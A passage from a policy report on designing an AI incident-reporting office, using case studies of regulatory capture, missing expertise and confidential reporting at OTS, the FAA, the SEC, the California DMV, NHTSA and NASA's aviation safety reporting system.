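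The Coast Guard's hours do not support this well. Its budget grew by 32% after inflation between fiscal 2001 and 2003, and the attacks explain its shift toward security better than the change of department does, because the shift began before the move. *Where to Place the U.S. Coast Guard For Success* (Stubbs, 2002) reports that port security went from under 2% of the service's activity to 56% after the attacks, when the Coast Guard was still in the Transportation Department. By fiscal 2003, port security took about 34% of the hours in GAO's count. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that other duties had regained some of their share by the time the Coast Guard changed departments.

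GAO's figures cannot settle the matter, though, because they leave out the duties most relevant to the theory. Coast Guard staff inspect commercial ships and enforce pollution rules mostly without boats or aircraft, so the hours include hardly any of that work. Cuéllar's *Hidden Environmental and Regulatory Implications of Homeland Security* describes pressure on these regulatory functions inside the department, and says that legislators from both parties had tried to protect them by keeping the Coast Guard out.

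Those legislators did win some protection. The 2002 law kept the Coast Guard intact, had its commandant report directly to the secretary, and barred the secretary from significantly reducing its missions. The Heritage Foundation's *Executive Summary* had opposed an earlier version because it would divide responsibility for the borders. The protection helps if a secretary tries to take ships away, but it does little when the Coast Guard itself sends a ship to a more urgent job.

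The Coast Guard's favored duty still displaces others. In January 2026 GAO told Congress that the service's focus on migrants had hurt its work against drug smuggling (Military Times, *Coast Guard hurt drug interdiction by focusing on migrants, GAO says*, 2026). The Coast Guard also had trouble measuring its migrant work, because cases in which it spotted migrants and another agency stopped them did not count toward its target. According to GAO, the service received nearly $25 billion in extra funding in fiscal 2025, so the next few years should show how far money can reduce this displacement.

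## Regulatory capture and how to tell it from mission conflict

Regulatory capture occurs when the companies an agency regulates have learned to steer its decisions. More money would have fixed much of what went wrong at FEMA, but it does less for a captured agency. Almost every regulatory disaster brings accusations of capture. Critics accused MMS of it, and Japan's parliamentary commission accused NISA. Telling capture from mission conflict matters because the remedies differ. Separating an agency's duties can relieve mission conflict, but a company that can steer an agency with two duties can probably still steer it when it has only one.

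The modern theory of regulatory capture dates from 1971, when the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually acquire regulation and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. One of his tests used American states' truck weight limits from the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where the roads were better, and where railroads hauled freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Together these factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheeled trucks. Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but later writers applied it to his idea.

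Stigler thought researchers should infer a regulation's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject this, because nearly every regulation benefits somebody and a search for winners will always find some. They ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

1. State what the public interest required, in a form that others could show to be wrong.
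2. Show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry intended this shift, and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases of capture, but they think false accusations are more common. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the public still does better than it would with no regulation. Stigler worried mostly about companies that use rules to keep out competitors. More recent complaints usually concern what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced, and this is the more likely danger for AI incident reports.

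Lax regulation is not by itself proof of capture. An agency may go easy on companies because the legislature wants it to, as Carrigan argues about the Minerals Management Service (MMS), because it has too few inspectors, or because its staff do not understand what they are regulating.

### How companies influence a regulator

Payment and job prospects are the most familiar means of capture. Carpenter and Moss mention a telecommunications commissioner who cast pivotal votes in the industry's favor and left just over a year later for a senior job at a regulated company. This looks bad, but she may have believed in her votes. Stronger evidence of capture would be job talks before the votes, or a pattern in which officials who later joined the industry had voted differently from colleagues who stayed.

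Companies can also control what an agency knows. An honest official who has only the company's data will tend to reach the company's conclusion. This could be capture if the company chose the data to produce that conclusion. If the company lied, it is fraud. If the agency had complete data but could not interpret it, the problem is a lack of skill.

A shared outlook, which the law professor James Kwak calls cultural capture, is the hardest kind of influence to prove. Regulators who deal with the same few companies every day may come to see problems as the companies do, without noticing. An agency's mission can produce the same outlook, as the Forest Service's foresters showed. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what would happen if the companies stopped trying to influence the agency, because leniency that comes from the mission would continue.

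### The Office of Thrift Supervision and its largest bank

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised thrifts, which are banks that specialize in home loans, and was funded mainly by the fees they paid. In fiscal 2010, these fees supplied $214 million of its $230 million in revenue (Office of Thrift Supervision, 2011). Its largest thrift, Washington Mutual, had paid about $30 million a year, which *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2010) put at 12% to 15% of the agency's budget. Washington Mutual had $307 billion in assets, and its collapse in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in US history.

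Lack of skill explains little of what went wrong in the Office of Thrift Supervision's (OTS) oversight of Washington Mutual. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) counts more than 500 serious deficiencies that OTS examiners identified at the bank and its subprime lending arm, Long Beach Mortgage, between 2004 and 2008. Yet the agency did not discuss enforcement internally until 2008. Its director, John Reich, called the bank "my largest constituent" in an email, and later attributed the word to habits from working in Congress.

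The OTS handbook is a fair measure of the public interest because the agency wrote it before the losses. In it, OTS warned examiners not to let profits excuse risky lending and described loans made without documents on a borrower's income or assets as unsafe. OTS ignored both warnings. One examiner wrote in 2005 that it was hard to justify more than "constantly nagging" a bank that had not lost much money. In 2007, when an official in Washington objected to the undocumented loans, the agency's western director told the lead examiner not to pass the objection on as agency policy.

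The subcommittee also found evidence that the bank sought leniency. In May 2006, a Washington Mutual official persuaded OTS to downgrade a "criticism" of the bank's lending to a "recommendation". This is a small example of capture, because the regulator softened its finding at the company's request.

In a larger example, federal bank regulators drafted guidance on risky mortgages in 2006. Washington Mutual's main product was a loan that let borrowers pay less than the interest due, so their debt could grow. The bank lobbied against strict limits on such loans, and the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) used the bank's data to argue for looser ones. After the regulators issued the guidance that October, OTS told the bank that the guidance was flexible because it mostly used "should" rather than "must". The bank had calculated that complying could cut its volume of these loans by a third, and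 its chief risk officer advised waiting to comply until regulators or public relations concerns forced it to.

The bank's intent and actions are clear in this case, but their effect on OTS is less clear. One OTS official called guidance on these loans "innate to the thrift industry", and the agency might well have defended the loans without any lobbying.

The fees are weaker evidence of capture than they first appear, because the subcommittee suggested only that OTS may have feared losing them. A thrift could leave OTS by converting to another kind of bank with a different regulator. Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, switched from another regulator to OTS in March 2007. If OTS held back because it feared Washington Mutual would leave, that resembles mission conflict more than capture. Its interest in surviving would have conflicted with its duty to supervise, even if Washington Mutual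 never threatened to leave.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, did not depend on such fees, and its record was mixed. It ordered another subprime lender, Fremont, to change its practices in March 2007, a year before OTS took even informal action against Washington Mutual. But the FDIC also accepted Washington Mutual's good rating until 2008 because the bank was making money. The Treasury's inspector general told the Senate that lax enforcement was "not unique to OTS". Capture probably made OTS worse than its peers, but the belief that profitable banks were safe affected them all.

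OTS also depended on Washington Mutual for facts. In 2005 the bank's investigators found fraudulent information in 83% of the loans they reviewed from one California office and 58% of those from another. Nobody told OTS, which learned of the fraud only after an insurer refused in 2007 to cover more of one loan officer's business. OTS also relied on the bank's record of whether managers had fixed the problems the agency found, although it kept its own record at every other thrift.

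Congress abolished OTS after the crisis and gave most of its work to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which is also funded by fees from banks.

### The FAA and the Boeing 737 MAX

A 1958 law gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a mission conflict by requiring it to promote civil aviation as well as keep it safe. Congress removed the duty to promote in 1996, a few months after a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people, though the law still requires the FAA to encourage the development of aviation.

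In March 2017 the FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX. The plane's new software, MCAS, could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. In a Boeing survey that month, 39% of the employees who did this work said they had experienced "undue pressure". In several cases, these employees did not pass on important safety information because no rule required them to.

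The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, blamed "regulatory capture". Their best evidence is that FAA managers overruled the agency's own specialists on the safety of the 737 MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection, neither of which concerned MCAS. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) quotes the claim that the managers acted "at the behest of Boeing". If they did, these decisions come close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test, although managers can also disagree with engineers in good faith.

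Ignorance better explains how the FAA handled Boeing's MCAS software, since its managers could hardly have traded away safety on a system whose dangers they did not understand. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from NASA, the FAA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, and had been too little involved, to judge for itself whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The panel urged the FAA to check whether its Boeing office had enough experienced specialists. It also held that extensive delegation need not make planes less safe if the FAA stays engaged. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury acquitted one of them the next year.

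Delegation created a different conflict for individual engineers. Boeing engineers who checked the plane for the FAA still depended on Boeing for their salaries and careers. Congress had authorized this arrangement, and Boeing did not have to capture engineers it already employed. Delegation also had a good record, with one passenger death on US airlines between 2010 and 2018. The House Transportation Committee thought this record had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

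The FAA's old mission of promoting aviation may have continued to influence the agency after Congress changed the law, as the focus on licensing persisted at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In a draft survey from February 2020, nearly half of the FAA safety staff who responded disagreed that the agency bases safety decisions on data regardless of outside pressure. The survey contractor also reported confusion about the FAA's role. But the survey came more than twenty years after the change in the law, and it can't show whether the confusion came from the old mission or from Boeing's influence.

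### Protections against capture

In *Insulating Agencies* (2010), the law professor Rachel Barkow asked how to design an agency that can withstand a powerful industry. Lawyers had usually called an agency independent if the president could not fire its leaders without good cause. Barkow argued that limiting removal protects an agency from only one source of pressure, because an industry can also influence it through the budget, the job market and Congress. She looked at funding, staffing, information and other overseers as well as appointment and removal.

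An agency that needs new money from legislators every year gives the industry's allies a yearly chance to punish it. Charging companies fees avoids that, but if only a few companies pay, the agency depends heavily on each one. If five frontier developers shared the cost of an incident office equally, each would supply 20% of its budget, more than Washington Mutual supplied to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). The risk of capture would be smaller than at OTS if the law fixed the fee and developers could not choose another office. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve instead. That protection still depends on political support, and in 2025 Congress cut the bureau's funding cap by almost half.

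Fixed terms and required qualifications make it harder to appoint a pliable director, and limits on removal protect a director who resists pressure. The Supreme Court weakened federal limits on removal in 2020, when it ruled that the president could dismiss the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. Staffing rules can bar officials from handling a former employer's cases or from joining a regulated company soon after they leave the agency.

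For incident reporting, the power to collect and publish information may matter most. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, one of Barkow's examples of a weak agency, must generally give a manufacturer 15 days to comment before publishing information that identifies a product. An AI office with a similar rule could not have named OpenAI as the source of the Hugging Face break-in before OpenAI named itself.

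A second regulator can act when the main one will not, but only if it can see the same evidence. The FDIC was the backup regulator for Washington Mutual. The main regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, denied the FDIC's examiner access to the bank's data, withheld office space at the bank for months, and in 2007 refused to let the FDIC review loan files. A second office for AI incidents would need its own legal right to the reports.

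All these protections also shield an agency from elected officials, who may have good reasons to change its course. If the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had resisted the political demand for more drilling, offshore drilling might have been safer, but the agency would also have overridden a choice that voters were entitled to make. The protections can also preserve capture, because a protected director who favors the industry is as hard to remove as one who resists it.

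The objection is weaker for an office that mainly gathers and publishes facts. If an incident office can investigate without permission but cannot write rules or halt a model's release, the legislature still decides what to do about its findings. An office with the power to stop AI training would need much closer democratic control.

### Whether AI developers have captured anyone

Capture is plausible in frontier AI because a few rich companies would send most of the reports, and they employ most of the people who can interpret them. OpenAI and Anthropic also each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025. That August, a political group called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law who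 was running for Congress.

AI companies do not all support the same policies, however. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. Such differences make it harder to say which policy would serve "the industry", though a company can also support rules that favor it over its rivals.

New York's law is the closest thing to a test case. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After technology companies lobbied against it, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed in December to a version that cut the maximums to $1 million and $3 million. The change favored the industry, but the governor also wanted the law to match California's more closely, which has public benefits, and New York kept a much shorter reporting deadline than California's. Elected officials also made the change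 openly, which Carpenter and Moss think makes weaker rules less likely to count as capture.

People have moved in both directions between the AI industry and government. Michael Kratsios, who became the White House's science and technology director in 2025, came from the AI company Scale AI. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to advise the White House on AI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the government's AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. These moves show that companies have access to officials and that officials have prospects at companies, but not that anyone changed a decision as a result. A ban on hiring from AI companies would keep an incident office from hiring many of the engineers it needs, so limits on staff handling a former employer's reports look like the better protection.

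Capture of an incident office would probably look like Washington Mutual's request in 2006, with a developer persuading officials that an event fell just below the legal threshold or that a warning could wait. The office could make this easier to detect by recording every contact with a developer and the reasons for every change to a classification, and by letting an outside auditor read those records. California's anonymized annual reports are unlikely to reveal a decision that officials changed at one company's request.

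## Expertise: what happens when an agency cannot read the reports it gets

An honest, independent and well-funded agency can still fail because its staff do not understand the reports they receive. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, received detailed warnings about Bernard Madoff for years without discovering his fraud. Officials at California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) attended a briefing on a driverless-car crash without learning that the car had dragged a woman along the street. Lack of expertise explains the SEC's failure better than the DMV's.

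### Three kinds of skill

Handling an incident report takes technical knowledge, investigative skill and an ability to spot patterns across reports. Technical knowledge lets an official tell from a model's records whether it deceived its developer or just made a mistake. Investigative skill means knowing what evidence should exist, who holds it, and how to check a company's account against a source the company does not control. Spotting patterns means recognizing when several minor reports describe one serious problem, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission failed to do before Three Mile Island.

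An agency's technical knowledge depends most on its hiring rules and pay. Until 2003, federal rules let the SEC hire lawyers quickly but made it recruit accountants, economists and examiners through a slower competitive process. An emergency office may have neither a job title for machine-learning engineers nor a competitive salary to offer them.

People learn to investigate mostly by doing it, so a host agency's skill at investigation depends on the work it already does. A bank examiner questions companies' records every week, while a disaster planner seldom does. Spotting patterns across reports depends more on how long staff stay, because someone has to remember the earlier reports. An agency that moves its staff around, or fills technical posts with one-year fellows, will lose that memory even if it hires excellent people.

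### The warnings about Bernard Madoff

Madoff paid older clients with newer clients' money while claiming to earn steady profits by buying large companies' shares and using options to limit losses. Harry Markopolos, a Boston analyst whose employer wanted to match Madoff's returns, concluded that they were impossible. He told Congress this took him four hours (The Washington Times, 2009).

Markopolos first wrote to the SEC in 2000, through Ed Manion, a former trader and portfolio manager in its Boston office. In testimony quoted in *Madoff whistleblower's inside the SEC story* (2009), Markopolos called Manion the only person there with the right industry background. But Manion could not open an investigation, and the official who could did not understand the analysis. The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, later concluded that this was probably why Boston neither pursued the complaint nor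 sent it to New York, where Madoff worked.

Boston did forward a second complaint in 2001, but the New York office declined to investigate. In 2005 Markopolos sent a longer version with about 30 warning signs. One was that Madoff's strategy would have required more options than the market contained. This time New York opened an investigation, but its enforcement staff doubted Markopolos almost from the start. They spent most of their effort on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether he had made adequate disclosures, questions that securities lawyers know how to answer.

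Madoff confessed in December 2008 to a fraud that investigators then estimated at about $50 billion. The following September, the SEC released a report by its inspector general, David Kotz (SEC, 2009). Kotz found that the agency had received "more than ample information" to justify a thorough investigation (ThinkAdvisor, *SEC Inspector General Report*, 2009). He found no evidence that improper ties to Madoff had influenced the staff, which counts against regulatory capture as the explanation.

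Kotz sharply criticized the examiners' lack of expertise. A Washington team that examined Madoff's firm in 2004 was all lawyers, and one member said the team's experience was in general litigation rather than trading. They looked for front-running, in which a broker trades ahead of clients' orders, because their supervisor considered it the team's specialty. New York examiners later began a separate examination without knowing about Washington's and learned of it from Madoff.

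The SEC lacked all three skills at different points. The Boston official did not understand the options analysis, and nobody combined what the two examination teams had learned. The most damaging failure was in investigation. The staff never checked with an independent third party that Madoff's trades had taken place, which would have required little knowledge of options. In his written statement, *Testimony of Harry Markopolos* (2009), Markopolos complained of "over-lawyering at the SEC", but an experienced fraud lawyer might well have made that check.

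Finding fraud was also clearly part of the SEC's mission. So even when a host's mission fits the duty, the right person may not read a report, or a reader like Manion may be unable to get anyone to act on it.

### Cruise and the California DMV

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM). The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise needed a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), an agency set up to license drivers and register cars. It also answered to the state's utilities commission and to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator.

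The fullest account of what Cruise told the regulators is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the utilities commission. The firm did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) also cautions that the firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and that the report leaves out GM's internal discussions.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged a pedestrian before the company briefed officials on October 3. The presenters planned to play a 45-second video from nine cameras and let it "speak for itself". At the NHTSA meeting, the video stopped before the car moved again, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. When a NHTSA official asked whether the car's sensors could detect a trapped pedestrian, Cruise's representative said yes, but prosecutors later established that the sensors had not detected this one.

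Cruise briefed the DMV next, within about an hour. Most of the Cruise employees who attended said the full video was played, with some interruptions, while DMV officials said it ended when the car first stopped. A search of the presenter's computer did not establish which account was right. Neither side disputes that Cruise said nothing about the dragging. One DMV official asked to see the video again to understand what the pedestrian had done. A driver-licensing agency would naturally ask who was at fault, but Cruise had also focused its presentation on the other driver.

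The DMV's background doesn't fully explain why it did not discover the dragging itself, since NHTSA's specialists learned no more from their briefing than the DMV did from its own. But NHTSA asked for the video file as its meeting ended and had it by early afternoon, and its staff found the dragging by watching it. The DMV did not ask for the full video until October 10 and, according to its suspension order, learned of the dragging from another government agency.

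The DMV had a crash form with space for a description, but Cruise read the rules as requiring that form only for cars on a testing permit. This car had a permit for regular service, so Cruise sent the DMV only an insurance form.

Once the DMV knew what to look for, it investigated well. Its October 10 letter specified the nine camera views and the exact period the video should cover. On October 13 Cruise instead showed a six-camera version that left out the low front cameras, and an official immediately asked where the nine-camera view was. Cruise uploaded the 45-second video that day. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly for the omission, and the company soon stopped operating.

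Cruise's written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, although the form asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who did not know about it drafted the first report, and the second said there was nothing to update. The company corrected the record on November 3, after GM urged it to. The financial penalties were small:

- NHTSA imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million in September 2024, as NHTSA's *Consent Order* records.
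- Cruise agreed in November 2024 to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.
- The state utilities commission fined it $112,500, as Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* notes.

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead anyone. Ten months later, Cruise admitted filing a false record with intent to influence a federal investigation.

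### The federal crash-reporting order

Cruise had to send NHTSA those written reports under a standing order the agency issued in June 2021. The order now names 106 companies and covers crashes in which an automated system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. The table gives the rules in force since June 2025, as NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes them.

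| Event | Driver-assistance system (a human must pay attention) | Automated driving system (no human needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital trip, air bag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report | Within 5 days |
| Lesser property damage | No report | By the 15th of the next month, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the car struck something, or no other vehicle was involved |
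| Near miss without any impact | No report | No report |

NHTSA's crash-reporting order makes up for some lack of expertise at both the companies and the agency. NHTSA chose a broad, objective definition of a crash so that companies would not have to make many judgment calls, and an allegation is enough to start the time limit for reporting. A clerk can check whether an air bag went off. California's rule on deceptive models, by contrast, requires both the company and the state to make a hard judgment.

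NHTSA's crash data can point to accidents worth investigating, but they cannot show which company's cars are safest. The order does not collect mileage, so a company with 50 crashes in 10 million miles looks five times worse than one with 10 crashes in 1 million miles, even though its crash rate is half as high. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* also warns that companies whose cars transmit more data may report more crashes simply because they hear about more of them.

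Outsiders see even less than NHTSA does, because companies can ask the agency to withhold the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for. Consumer Reports (2026) supports the order but objects that these redactions may hide critical details.

NHTSA's investigators look for patterns. Their 2023 investigation of Cruise combined two crash reports filed under the order with two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks, as NHTSA explained when it closed the case. In July 2026 the agency's head told self-driving companies to fix a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Popa (2026), in *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*,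 reports that driverless cars had been blocking ambulances. A car can block an ambulance without hitting anything, so the order would miss many such cases.

In May 2026 NHTSA asked the White House budget office to reinstate its approval of the order for three more years. Companies don't have to answer a federal information request without this approval, which was last granted in March 2023. NHTSA kept the rules unchanged and rejected proposals to add near misses, mileage and independent checks, mostly because they would burden companies or delay reports. It also plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

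### Ways to acquire the missing skills

Hiring specialists gives an agency the most lasting skill, but they also need authority. Manion's industry experience was of little use while someone who did not understand the complaint decided how to handle it. Specialist offices are also easy to cut. Federal layoffs in early 2025 removed some staff from NHTSA's small automated-vehicle office.

Borrowing experts is quicker than hiring them. Federal law lets agencies lend employees to state governments, normally for up to two years, so a state emergency office could borrow an engineer from the federal standards institute. FEMA's nuclear program uses a looser arrangement, in which the technical agency keeps its experts and gives the emergency agency their conclusions. Either arrangement must be in place before an incident, because an office with 72 hours to act has no time to negotiate one. When borrowed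 staff return to their own agency, the office also loses their knowledge of past cases.

An agency can hire contractors for skills it needs only occasionally, such as reconstructing the actions of thousands of AI agents. Most importantly, they would have to work for the agency rather than the company involved. In the Cruise case, the engineering consultants worked for Cruise, and when the FAA delegated checks on the 737 MAX, Boeing employed the people who did them. An office receiving AI incident reports would have to choose and pay its own contractors, give them legal access to confidential records, and employ someone who can judge their work.

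Compelling companies to hand over their records may be the cheapest remedy. NHTSA learned more from the one video it promptly requested than from any question its staff asked at the briefing. Its 2024 settlement with Cruise required the company to report every 90 days on its mileage by zip code, software updates, traffic violations and safety measures, which filled some of the gaps in the general order. But someone still has to make sense of the records, and few government offices could have matched METR and Redwood's six-day reconstruction of the Hugging Face incident.

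### How an unlikely host could build expertise

The California DMV is fairly good evidence that an unlikely agency can handle incident reports. It missed the most important fact about the Cruise crash at first, but within three weeks it had obtained the evidence, challenged an incomplete account of the crash, and taken Cruise's driverless cars off the state's roads. It had a branch for autonomous vehicles, regular contact with the companies, and the power to suspend Cruise's permit. The SEC also rebuilt some of its expertise without giving up its duties. In 2010 it created specialized enforcement units and a central office to sort tips, though nobody can count how many frauds it would have missed without them.

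An emergency office or financial regulator could probably do the same for AI with a small team, because so few companies train frontier models. Ten people, at a full cost of $300,000 each, would cost $3 million a year. The team would need engineers who can read a model's records, at least one experienced investigator, and an analyst who expects to stay. Its head should be able to demand records on the first day and issue a warning without having to convince a disaster official or bank examiner that the engineers are right.

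Keeping engineers who can understand incident reports may be harder than hiring them. If only serious incidents reached the office, they might go months without a report to read, and the host agency might give them other work. They would have steady work if they also read the risk summaries that large developers already file in California and any near misses that companies report voluntarily. That would also give them some idea of what is normal before a serious report arrives.

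## Candour: why reports are sometimes kept away from the enforcer

Skilled staff can only analyze what people tell them. Pilots, engineers and companies will report fewer mistakes if they expect to be punished for reporting them. But an office that promises not to punish anyone gives up some accountability in order to learn more, because it loses one way of making companies careful.

Suppose a company would be fined $1 million for an incident and another $1 million for hiding it, and the regulator has a 20% chance of discovering a hidden incident. Hiding the incident then costs $400,000 on average and reporting it costs $1 million, so the company doesn't report it. Forgiveness is not the only way to change that. In this invented example, the regulator could forgive more than 60% of the first fine, raise the fine for hiding above $4 million, or raise its chance of finding out above 50%.

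Aviation relies heavily on forgiveness. It also keeps reports of near misses away from the FAA, the agency that punishes pilots.

### The FAA's failed attempt to collect reports

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that this airline warned its own pilots, but nobody had a system for warning everyone else. United Airlines had told the FAA that such clearances confused its crews. Linda Connell, a retired NASA official, says in *Secret is safe*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, that the FAA did not know what to do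 with the information.

The FAA began collecting reports itself at the end of April 1975. If anyone involved in an incident reported it in writing within five days, the agency would waive discipline for everyone involved, except for accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence or willful misconduct. The FAA circular announcing the offer, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), acknowledged that fear of enforcement might be suppressing reports. But it promised anonymity only to people who asked for it in writing, and only as far as the law allowed, and the form went straight to FAA headquarters.

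Hardly anyone used the program. Connell says it received no reports in its first six months, while *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes the flow of reports as light.

Pilots had reasons to distrust the FAA. In 1968 it had started a similar program for near collisions in the air. It withdrew its promise of immunity after about a year, reports fell sharply, and by 1971 it had abandoned the program. Many people in aviation also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data they had given it for a study of near collisions. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the reports.

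The FAA therefore turned to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and was already studying human error in flight. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on April 15, 1976, and the number of reports rose about tenfold, according to Eisenbraun. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976) shows that the waiver of discipline had barely changed. This is unusually good evidence that the choice of recipient matters, because governments that split up nuclear and oil regulators mostly changed the rules and budgets too. The move to NASA may not explain the whole increase, though. NASA promised anonymity to everyone, and the FAA gained the support of pilots' and controllers' groups by agreeing to keep airlines' names and aircraft models out of the database.

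### How NASA strips a report of names

NASA's staff first check each report for crimes and accidents. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, and leave the reporter's name on both. They also pick out urgent hazards for immediate handling.

An analyst with experience in that branch of aviation then reads the report and may phone the reporter with questions. In 1979 about 16% of reports needed a call. When the analyst has enough detail, NASA stamps the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name and sends it back as a receipt, without keeping a copy. The analyst also removes the names of other people and companies, and may replace an airport's name with "ZZZ". After that, NASA could not identify the reporter even if the FAA asked. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety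 Reporting Program* (2021), NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

One early report came from a pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night. Controllers had assigned him an altitude of 3,500 feet. After asking at least three times, he learned that the minimum safe altitude in the area was 4,800 feet. It was the second such report. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures.

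By April 2026 ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports, and it now usually gets over 10,000 a month. It has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports, but it cannot order anyone to act on the alerts.

### The fight over immunity

Reynard's *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* describes two protections that ASRS offered. Use immunity stopped the FAA from using a report as evidence against anyone. Transactional immunity waived the penalty for the event itself, even if the FAA learned of it from somebody else.

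In March 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would end the waiver. He said it had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324, so the agency may have lost about a quarter of its cases to the waiver. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. "Freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another," Bond argued. He also said that the FAA's regional directors had learned nothing significant from ASRS.

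John Burton, the congressman whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, disputed these figures. He found that the FAA had missed the 45-day deadline for asking NASA about a report in about 28% of the blocked cases. In another 40%, he found faults in the FAA's own equipment or procedures.

The two sides compromised that summer. The waiver now protects only the person who files the report, not everyone involved, and that person must prove they filed it within 10 days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and under the current rules the person must have had no other violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record that a violation took place.

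Eisenbraun worried that the narrower waiver would discourage some people from reporting. Yet reports grew from more than 5,000 a year in the late 1970s to 94,302 in 2017. More flying and easier filing probably explain much of the growth, but the change did not ruin the system. About 42% of reports involve no broken rule, according to AOPA. Reynard, who directed ASRS, thought such a system might conceivably start without transactional immunity but could not work without use immunity. He also thought the original waiver was so broad that keeping it would eventually have ended the program.

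### Why Congress moved the NTSB out of the Transportation Department

The NTSB began in 1967 as an independent agency within the new Transportation Department, which also contained the FAA. Congress removed it from the department with *Public Law 93-633* (1975). The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* quotes Congress's reasoning that no agency could investigate properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other. The department set rules for transportation and ran parts of it, so an accident could expose the department's own mistakes. In the TWA crash a month before the law, for example, the confusion was about instructions from the FAA's controllers. The law also lets the board send its budget requests and testimony to Congress without another agency's approval.

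The board cannot fine anyone or order a change, but recipients had carried out 82% of the more than 12,700 recommendations it had closed by August 2024. That figure may overstate the board's influence, because the board decides what to recommend and can avoid asking for things it expects companies to refuse.

The board still needed outside expertise after it was moved. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* describes criticism that the board relies heavily on experts from companies with a stake in the outcome. Some critics wanted it to use government laboratories and universities instead. An investigator of AI incidents would face the same problem, with fewer outside experts to call on.

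### Vioxx and the problem of judging one's own approvals

An agency that has approved a product may be reluctant to believe bad news about it, since acting on the news can mean admitting a mistake. The FAA was in this position after certifying the 737 MAX. The best-known example in medicine is Vioxx, a Merck painkiller that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in May 1999.

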